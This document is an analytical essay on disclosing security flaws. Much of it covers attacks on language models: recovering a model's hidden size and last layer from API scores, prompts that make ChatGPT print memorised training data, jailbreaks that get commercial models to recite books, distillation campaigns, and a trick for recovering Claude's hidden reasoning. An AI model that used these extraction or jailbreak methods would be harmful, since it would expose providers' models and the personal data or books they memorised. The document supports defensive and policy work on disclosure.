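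Because computers round their numbers, in practice the rank doesn't stop rising exactly at the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues looked instead at singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction and drop sharply after the last real one. They tested this on six open models with known hidden sizes, and their estimates were off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found on closer study that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

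The same answers reveal nearly all of W. If the 3,000 lists of scores form the columns of a table Q, then Q = W·H, where H contains the 3,000 hidden vectors. A standard calculation can split Q into two tables of the same shapes as W and H. But it can't distinguish W from W·G, where G is any invertible table with 2,048 rows and columns, because

W·H = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·H)

Both versions give the same scores for every prompt, so the attacker recovers the last layer only up to a linear transformation. In this example, W has about 205 million numbers, and the unknown table G has about 4 million, or 2% as many.

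### What the attack cost and how the team disclosed it

Extracting the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048, which nobody had confirmed before. Finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, cost $200 or $800 depending on the version. The team estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not do so, to keep the parameters secure.

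A thief would gain little from the hidden size or the last layer. The hidden size gives a rough idea of how large the whole model is, but the last layer is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers. They wrote that the theft had no immediate practical consequences. The result mattered because nobody had extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed language model before.

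The team asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything and received it for five models. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and sent advance copies of the paper to others that a variant might affect. After OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes, the team deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper came out. The team published the hidden sizes of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had retired, but withheld the size of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request.

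The team told all the providers together to avoid protecting one company's model while exposing another's. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, so researchers without such ties might have found these arrangements harder to make. Asking permission also let the provider decide what outsiders could test. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too, but the only commercial models in the published results are the five that OpenAI approved.

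The attack worked because the APIs combined two features. One showed the scores of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Removing the second feature would have stopped the attack, but developers use it to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. Blocking requests that use both features would make the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider could also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or add false dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is.

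### A second team finds the same leak

At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) at the University of Southern California found the leak independently. They queried gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024 and released their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by March.

"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" gave an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, the number that Carlini's team had withheld. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose a power of two, and errors in the data could only have pushed the estimate up, the paper guessed that the true width was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, and the paper suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number at a time. OpenAI's request therefore kept only the exact, confirmed figure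 secret, since competitors could read an estimate for free.

A long embargo would have failed. If Carlini's team had waited until OpenAI retired gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues would have published first, perhaps before Google and OpenAI had changed their APIs. But a short embargo was useful, because the providers could make the change on their own servers without customers having to install anything.

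There was reason to expect others to find the leak, because researchers had described the mathematical limit in 2018 and any customer could use the two features. When a finding combines well-known mathematics with a documented product, the finder should assume that someone else will soon find it too. Carlini and colleagues instead took the second discovery as evidence that malicious people would probably have found the leak. That is weaker evidence, because it is a single coincidence and Finlayson, who had already published research on the same limit, was unusually likely to notice the leak.

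The two teams also disagreed about whether the leak was a flaw. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see it as a feature, because customers could use it to check what they were paying for. The set of score lists that a model can produce works as a fingerprint that differs even between successive versions from the same training run. If the scores change but the fingerprint stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. A completely different fingerprint probably means the provider has retrained the whole model. The same test could expose a company that secretly sells an open model whose licence forbids commercial use.

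They judged that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. They also doubted that hiding the scores would achieve much. They estimated that hiding them for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would raise the price of the fingerprint from about $500 to $16,000, but one person could pay that once and publish the result for everybody. When a fix takes something useful away from customers, a private period has another drawback, because only the provider weighs its secrecy against customers' ability to check the product.

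### Memorised text in ChatGPT

Extracting training data can do more harm than extracting parameters, because the text may contain personal information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop acting as a chatbot and print passages of web text. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for $200, and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many.

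OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team had to show indirectly that these passages came from it. The team compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web and counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. To choose that threshold, the team looked at news articles newer than the comparison text. Apart from quotations, none shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the older text, so a match of 50 was very unlikely to be chance.

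ChatGPT had seemed about 50 times more private than other models under earlier attacks. The new prompt made it recite training data 150 times as often as those attacks had. Training it to be a helpful assistant had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it. OpenAI could block the prompt, but the text would remain in the model's parameters, and a different prompt might extract it.

Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90 days. The 50-day delay in telling OpenAI is harder to defend than the 90-day wait to publish, because OpenAI could not start on a remedy until it knew of the problem. In early August, several other people came across the same trick, and at least one posted about it publicly. None of them realised that the output was training data, and Nasr's team had not realised it at first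 either. So for several weeks an attacker could have read about the trick while OpenAI had not yet heard that it revealed training data. The researchers may have needed the time to verify their result, but they could have sent OpenAI a preliminary warning.

The prompt didn't work on any of the other commercial models the team tried, so there was no reason to delay publishing the ChatGPT result for other companies' sake. The team also generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and recovered between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorised strings from each. It shared these findings with the developers, but waiting made even less difference for open models because the developers could not recall released copies.

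### Whole books from commercial models

Two years later, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce books. The researchers gave each model a book's opening words, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a simple jailbreak. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was recovered in the best run on each model, counting only long passages that were nearly word for word.

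| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The team used different settings for each model and did not try to extract as much as possible from any of them, so the table is not a ranking. This book was also an extreme case, since most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books the team tried recovered no more than 10% of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of four books, two from those 11 and two in the public domain.

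The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. The team says all of them except xAI acknowledged the notice. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, though nothing suggests that the notice was the reason. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper came out in January 2026.

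Providers have since replaced all four models, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much the current ones would recite. But the case shows that a 90-day period can achieve little when the flaw is in what a model has learned.

### When the text belongs to someone else

In most of the cases so far, the people at risk have been the vendor's customers, who can install a fix or stop using the product. When a model reproduces someone's text, the person harmed may never have used the model. They can't install a fix, they probably don't know that the model contains their text, and the provider may have no way to contact them.

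How much secrecy protects such people depends on what an attacker must already know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish text that an attacker can extract without access to the training data from text that the model completes when given its true beginning. The ChatGPT attack needed no such access, so it could reveal a stranger's address to someone who had never seen it. Publishing the method puts that stranger at greater risk until the provider blocks it. The book attack started from the opening of a published novel that anyone could already buy. The novelist's loss is legal and financial, and a few months' secrecy does little to reduce it.

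Secrecy can even hurt book authors, because extraction results are evidence in copyright cases. Two American courts have found that training a model on books can be fair use, a defence against copyright claims. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the authors hadn't shown that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court, in a ruling now under appeal, found that memorised text can be an infringing copy in the model as well as in its output. An author in such a case would want to know about a successful extraction at once. The provider would rather fix or retire the model first, after which the author could no longer repeat the test.

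Researchers usually report privately to the provider alone, whose interests conflict with the rights holder's. A researcher can partly correct for this by keeping complete records of the test and telling the rights holder about the finding once the embargo ends, or earlier if a court is about to decide. The researcher has fewer options with personal data, because contacting thousands of people may be impossible and searching for them means handling information that should have stayed private.

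In either case the finder can describe the result without publishing the extracted text. Ahmed and colleagues released complete comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. Those comparisons show readers how close the copies are without infringing anyone's rights.

### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker can use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to copy a model's abilities without having its parameters. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can distill those models without permission, which is a form of model extraction.

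Copying a small, specialised model can be very cheap. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. Search engines use such models to turn text into lists of numbers so that they can compare meanings. Each copy cost under $300. The larger copy of Cohere's model did as well as the original on searches like those in the copy's training data, but on a wider set of tests it scored 47.1, against 52.8 for the original.

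The two providers had no bug to fix, because the researchers used the service as any customer would. A provider can only make copying slower and more expensive, or try to recognise the customers who are doing it. Attackers already know the method, and the provider, rather than an outside researcher, discovers an attack by studying its own traffic. Nobody outside the company sets a deadline, so the provider decides when to tell the public and how much to say.

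### What laboratories published in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and traced them using internet addresses, account data and information from other companies. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month.

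In late June, Anthropic's letter to American lawmakers about Alibaba became public. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the letter's claim of 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), published on 10 September, covered several more campaigns. The American radio station WDEZ reported Anthropic's updated figure for Alibaba.

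| Company | Period observed in 2026 | Exchanges | Time from end of period to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, first report | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 3 weeks |
| Alibaba, second report | May to July | Over 151 million | About 6 weeks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | At least 6 weeks |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | At least 6 weeks |
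| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 4 months |

The American government was slower, with the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issuing a joint advisory in September, nearly two years after the earliest campaign it describes. The advisory names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

Outsiders can't check most of these accusations, because the evidence is in private account records. The government's advisory also has errors in its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later. Still, several American companies and three agencies have described the same practice, so the general claim is much better supported than any single figure.

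Anthropic published these reports faster than many vendors publish warnings about their own products, yet it had issued no public warning when Aonan Guan hijacked its coding agent. It had more reason to publicize distillation, because the blame falls on a competitor and because Anthropic has used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported.

### Who gained from the reports

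Other AI companies and cloud providers probably gained the most, because Anthropic privately gave them technical indicators, such as signs that link accounts to a campaign. It published only a general description. This was sensible because the people running these campaigns adapt quickly, so a public list of the exact warning signs would soon have been out of date. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

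The private warnings are most useful before the copied model is released, especially if it will be open-weight. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu prepared for the release of GLM 5.3 by turning public vulnerability records into hacking exercises and collecting an American model's solutions. It first tried Anthropic's Fable, but switched because of Fable's safeguards to models it considered less protected. Anyone can now download GLM 5.3, so if Anthropic is right, distillation has helped give attackers the tools to rediscover flaws that finders are still keeping secret.

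Public accusations do not seem to have deterred anyone. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and over 23 million in the three months to July. For DeepSeek, the figure went from 150,000 to 12.1 million in two weeks. At least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges came after the period covered by the June letter, unless the second count included earlier traffic that the first had missed. Better detection may explain part of these increases.

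Uren had expected this. He describes a grey market in which intermediaries sell Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they sell records of the customers' conversations to companies that train models. Students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for this access, so the market would survive even if the AI companies withdrew. He also thinks the American government lacks the leverage to punish those companies. In June it declined to put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with China. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by 18 September China was threatening its own countermeasures.

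The Chinese companies' own customers most urgently needed a warning. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Anthropic found working passwords and keys in this traffic, including credentials for a Russian government database and for several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi's campaign exposed names, contact details and business data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

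These customers are third parties, like the people whose text a model has memorised, but they could have protected themselves, for example by replacing a stolen key, if they had known that someone else had seen it. Anthropic's report did not name them, so a customer who read it in September could learn only that their data might have been involved. A direct warning in July would have been far more useful. Anthropic could have sent one at least to the customers it could identify from the traffic, although a company might reasonably hesitate before contacting a foreign defence agency.

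### Defences at the end of 2026

The most valuable target is now a model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, because a competitor can learn more from it than from the answer. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary and a coded marker that its system uses to retrieve the full reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn these markers back into the full text in a new conversation.

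Unlike distillation in general, this was a specific vulnerability that Anthropic could fix on its own servers. It described the trick publicly in September, while it was still introducing new defences. Two of the companies most interested in Claude's reasoning were already using the trick, so they learned nothing new from the publication. A smaller competitor might have. Customers had nothing to install, so Anthropic could have left out the mechanism for another month without making them less safe.

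The new defences seem to work much better than the accusations did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives early evidence that they cut how much data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less reasoning. One measure, which Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, stops new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

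Some of these defenses also affect honest customers, as restrictions on token scores did in 2024. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could still mean hundreds of mistakes in a million requests, and Anthropic may charge for a request even when it blocks the answer. The American agencies recommend making answers subtly worse for suspected distillers. This is harder to notice than a block, so an honest customer who is wrongly suspected may rely on a worse answer. The agencies also say that distillers already test answers for this kind of tampering, so the most careful of them may notice it before an honest customer does.

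Companies can buy conversations that other people have had with Claude, and filters on fraudulent accounts can't prevent this. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors, which got them from apps and resellers. Martindale considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. If distillers are buying more of their data elsewhere, the October figures may overstate how much harder copying has become.

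### Which extraction results are urgent

Researchers who discover that a model reveals personal data should tell the provider the day they recognise the danger, even if measuring how much the model has memorised will take weeks. If the data include passwords or keys, whoever can identify the owners should tell them too. Publishing the method is much less urgent, because the public can't remove anything from the model and some readers would use the method to look for other people's data.

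Other providers need to hear about signs of an active distillation campaign just as urgently, because the same company is probably using their models too and can change its accounts within a day. The public can wait longer to hear which company was responsible, since taking an extra month to check the attribution does little harm and a false accusation would be hard to take back.

A finding that books can be extracted from a model is less urgent for most readers, but it can matter a great deal to an author with a case in court. Waiting 90 days to publish is reasonable if the finder preserves the evidence, but there is little reason to wait longer for a provider that has not managed to stop the copying.

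Researchers can wait longest to publish the hidden size or last layer of a particular model. These details help an attacker very little, and they become harmless when the provider retires the model. The method for extracting them is worth publishing as soon as the providers known to be affected have changed their APIs. Otherwise, the next company to launch a model may offer the same two features together without knowing what they reveal.

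## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

Anyone who finds a security flaw, whether in an API or a processor, has to decide what to publish, whom to tell first and how long to wait. Six questions cover most of what matters in these decisions. They apply to publication, not to the private report, which is nearly always urgent.

### Six questions

1. Is anyone already exploiting the flaw? If so, users need a warning at once, whether or not a fix exists.
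2. How soon will someone else find it? The finder's own effort is a good clue. If a public AI model found the flaw in one run, other people's runs will find it too. If the search took a specialist months, the flaw may stay hidden for years.
3. Can anyone fix it, and by when? Waiting makes most sense when the fix is likely to be ready before attackers find the flaw.
4. Would the details help defenders more than attackers? The answer can differ for a warning, a workaround, a technical description and exploit code, so the finder should ask about each.
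5. Who must know first? This usually means the vendor, but also anyone who needs time to prepare, such as Linux distributions or companies that host an AI model.
6. Can the finder release part of it now? Users can often have a warning or a workaround long before it is safe to publish the details.

The first question is whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because that alone can settle the publication date. If they aren't, the date depends on whether a fix or an attack will come first. It is worth working out how much to reveal only after the date is settled.

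Finders should ask the maintainer for a fix date instead of estimating one from how quickly the project fixed earlier flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. A project that used to fix a flaw within a week may now have a long queue of them.

People disagree about how much AI has changed the answer on rediscovery. Valsorda describes the old arrangement as a trade in which the finder supplied insight and kept quiet, and the maintainer responded quickly and gave credit. He thinks finders now have little to offer, because maintainers can run the same models and the hard part is working out which results are real. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the Linux company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a human process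 based on trust, despite AI's speed.

People who find flaws in AI systems often struggle to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that affected several developers. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model's version as well as its name, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product.

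Finders can now also consider giving early notice to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for flaws. When Gold Eagle launched in July, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that it would coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them. At that point, the government had not said which agency would run it daily or how it would protect the data. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, warn that keeping so many sensitive findings in one place will attract attackers. Until the government explains the safeguards, a finder has little reason to send Gold Eagle full technical details of a flaw that a single vendor can fix.

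### How CERT/CC decides whether to publish

CERT/CC helped develop a method called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which turns security decisions into short tables. CERT/CC's *Coordinator Publication Decision* gives the table for a coordinator that is considering an advisory. It has three inputs, each with three possible values:

- Supplier involvement: the vendor has a fix ready, is working on one, or is uncooperative or unresponsive.
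- Exploitation: there is no sign of it, a public exploit or well-known method exists, or reliable evidence shows that real attackers are using the flaw.
- Value added: the advisory would be the first public account, would add to or correct existing ones, or would add little.

These make 27 combinations, and the coordinator publishes in 14 of them. The whole table reduces to three rules.

| What the advisory would add | When the coordinator publishes |
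|---|---|
| It would be the first public account | Always |
| It would improve on existing accounts | If attackers are using the flaw, or if a public exploit exists and the vendor is unresponsive |
| Little | Only if attackers are using the flaw and the vendor is unresponsive |

This is a sensible way for a coordinator to avoid repeating what everyone already knows. It is much less useful to a finder, who is nearly always publishing the first account and so will nearly always get the answer "publish". The method also assumes that the embargo is over, so the table can't help anyone choose how long an embargo should be. It doesn't account for rediscovery or for how much detail to include. CERT/CC designed it for its own decisions and expects finders to need different rules.

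CERT/CC's point that a decision not to publish can be revisited, while publication can't be undone, still applies here. A finder who decides to wait should therefore write down which new facts would change that decision and watch for them.

### When a government finds the flaw

US government agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying, police work or military operations. Unlike CERT/CC, these agencies can gain from leaving a flaw unfixed.

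The process dates from 2010 and its current rules from 2017. National Security Council staff coordinate it so that no single agency controls the outcome. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to an interagency board. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether the vendor would fix it and users would install the fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for government operations and the effects on American companies and foreign relations.

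The board usually decides either to disclose the flaw or to keep it secret, but it can also tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limit how agencies use it. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, as reported in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Ten of them were cases from earlier years that agencies had reconsidered, so later reviews change some decisions. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders can't tell what share it disclosed. The government can't tell how much protection its disclosures brought because, according to the appendix, agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched.

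According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, loopholes let agencies exclude some flaws from the board's review, and agencies report the number of excluded flaws only to congressional committees, in a classified document. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes a law that would make coordinated disclosure the default and make the board's reasoning less secret. The default would help most in close cases, because an agency would have to argue for keeping a flaw secret.

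A yearly review is also too slow for flaws that AI can find. If others have a 50% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, they have about a 94% chance of finding it before the next review. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will soon find so many.

### Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

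In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. It called the staged release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual wait of a month or so before disclosing a software flaw.

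Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the comparison held. They proposed judging each publication by what it would add for attackers and for defenders:

| Question | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Would they get the knowledge anyway? | Yes |  Yes |
| Could they understand and apply it? | Yes | Yes |
| Would more people start working on a defence? | | Yes |
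| Does an effective defence exist? | | Yes |
| How hard is it to get the defence to everyone? | | Yes |

In the table, "yes" marks the side each question is about. The result is a comparison of forms of release, such as the basic idea, detailed results, code, the trained model or an easy-to-use tool.

Publication most helps attackers of intermediate skill. The least skilled can't use what they read, and the most skilled could have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". AI models probably lower both ends of it, because they let weaker attackers apply a technical description and let stronger ones find the flaw without it. It is unclear whether this makes the zone wider or narrower.

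Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every finder publishes because someone else might, nobody waits. The chance that attackers will find the flaw on their own still matters when deciding whether to publish.

Software norms favour disclosure partly because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Misuse of AI can be even harder to prevent. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate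 a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and will do so more often than publishing computer security research.

The framework assigns no weights to its questions, so two people can answer them all the same way and still disagree about the result. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science. The contrast between software and AI has also weakened since 2020. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November 2026, while an AI provider can sometimes close a leak in its own API within days. How easy a flaw is to fix is therefore a better guide to publication than whether it is in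 ordinary software or an AI system.

### Where consequences and rights give different answers

CERT/CC, the American agencies, and Shevlane and Dafoe all judge disclosure mainly by its effects. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) invented cases in which judging by effects conflicts with respecting people's rights. They based the cases on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

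In one case, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has closed. Nobody can update the implant, but patients still use it and doctors still give it to new patients. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. No attacker will ever use the flaw, even if it becomes public, and publishing it would teach other researchers nothing. If the researchers told only doctors, the news would leak, so the researchers can only publish the flaw or tell nobody.

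The researchers should say nothing if only the consequences matter. Some patients would have the implant removed or refuse it, and others would live in fear of an attack that will never come. Suppose 10,000 people have the implant and the news leads 1% of them to give it up. Those patients would lose about 1,000 years of life in total, and disclosure would prevent no attacks. But if patients' rights come first, the researchers should disclose the flaw, because patients are entitled to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most of them would rather not know.

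Kohno and colleagues do not say which answer is right. The argument from rights seems strongest for new patients, who are about to agree to an operation without knowing something that might change their minds. The case is artificial, since no finder can be certain that attackers will never use a flaw. In practice, a regulator could ask doctors to explain the risk, which would cause less alarm than a headline. But the case shows a limit to partial release, because withholding the technical details would not help when the warning itself does the harm.

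Concern for consequences sometimes favours disclosure. In another case, a reviewer for a scientific conference reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in her employer's product. Telling her employer could protect millions of users, but she has promised to keep submissions secret, so the argument from duty favours silence.

Kohno and colleagues also test the usual rule of telling the vendor first against different scenarios. In the simplest, both approaches support the rule. In another, the vendor would sue to block publication and never write a patch, so telling it first would leave users worst off, with neither a fix nor a warning. In a third, the vendor would sue the researchers but start on a patch immediately, so telling it first would help users but harm the researchers.

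### Five invented findings

The answers below are assumptions, chosen to make the five cases differ.

| Finding | Under attack? | When others will find it | Time to a fix | Who gains more from technical details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw | Yes | Attackers already have | About a week | Attackers until the fix, then defenders |
| Flaw in an open-source library | No | Within weeks, using a public AI model | Six weeks | Attackers until the fix, then defenders |
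| Flaw in the design of a chip | No | Perhaps in a year or more | Six months | Attackers until most machines have the fix |
| API that leaks some of a model's parameters | No | Within months | Days | Defenders, once providers have changed their APIs |
| Text that switches off an open-weight model's safeguards | No | Unknown | Never, for released copies | Attackers |

The next table gives a reasonable plan for each. The middle column shows what the finder should still publish if no fix exists by the deadline.

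| Finding and deadline | Day 0 | At the deadline, without a fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw, 7 days | Everything to the vendor; to the public, a warning, signs of attack and any workaround | Further details that users need to protect themselves, but no exploit code | Technical details at once; exploit code at least a month later |
| Library flaw, 30 days | Everything to the maintainers, with a suggested patch; nothing to the public | A warning and any workaround; technical details after 14 more days | Technical details at once; exploit code at least a month later |
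| Chip flaw, 180 days by agreement | Everything to the chip makers and the companies writing software defences; nothing to the public | A warning and any workaround; technical details on a new, fixed date | Technical details once the main operating systems have updates; exploit code months later |
| Leaking API, 30 days | Everything to every provider known to be affected; nothing to the public | The method, but no extracted parameters | The method; the parameters only after the provider retires the model |
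| Open-weight model, 30 days | Everything to the developer and the main hosting companies; nothing to the public | A warning that names the model, the kind of misuse and any available filters | No complete fix will come, so the text stays private while people still use the model |

The library's maintainers need six weeks to fix the flaw, so they will miss the 30-day deadline but finish just within the 14 extra days. The finder should still publish the warning on day 30, because other people's AI models are likely to find the flaw at any time. Before the corrected code becomes public, the finder should make sure the distributions know how urgent the fix is.

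The finder of the API leak can publish the method even if a provider has done nothing, because the provider could have acted within days and bears most of the loss itself. A leak of customers' conversations would need a different plan, because it would harm people who had no say in the delay.

Hosting companies need time to add filters before the warning about the open-weight model appears, so there is a deadline even though nobody can repair the released copies. The finder can give the text privately to testers who check whether a filter works.

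### When rediscovery is fast but the fix is slow

Suppose a second team reports the same chip flaw on day 60, having found it with a public AI model. Nobody has seen an attack, and the fix is still four months away. The second report is a reason to publish soon, because attackers could use the same model to find the flaw. But publishing before the fix is ready would reveal the flaw to every attacker at once, which is a reason to wait.

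CERT/CC's approach favours waiting. It would end the embargo early for attacks or public discussion of the details, but not for a second private report, so the first public account would come after the agreed embargo ended on day 180. Under its current rule, Project Zero would publish everything on day 90 unless it made an exception.

The criteria in the VEP and in Shevlane and Dafoe include reasons to publish and reasons to withhold, but do not settle which should prevail. Publication helps attackers less if they can find the flaw themselves, and helps users less if they can't get a fix. Both schemes also allow for options between silence and full disclosure, which are more useful here than either extreme.

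The choice then depends on whether a workaround exists. In the exposure model, with a 50% chance of rediscovery every 90 days, publishing everything on day 60 reduces exposure only if at least about 41% of users can protect themselves immediately. The real threshold would be higher, because attacks usually increase after publication. Few home users could protect themselves from a faulty chip, but a handful of cloud companies could protect many customers.

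The finder and the chip makers should therefore tell those companies on day 60 and bring forward any workaround. If the workaround doesn't reveal the flaw, they can publish it as soon as it is ready and keep the technical details private until the fix is out. If it reveals the flaw, they should give the companies a short time to install it and then publish it with an explanation, since skilled attackers would work out the rest anyway. If there is evidence of an attack, or someone publicly guesses the flaw correctly, they should stop waiting at once.
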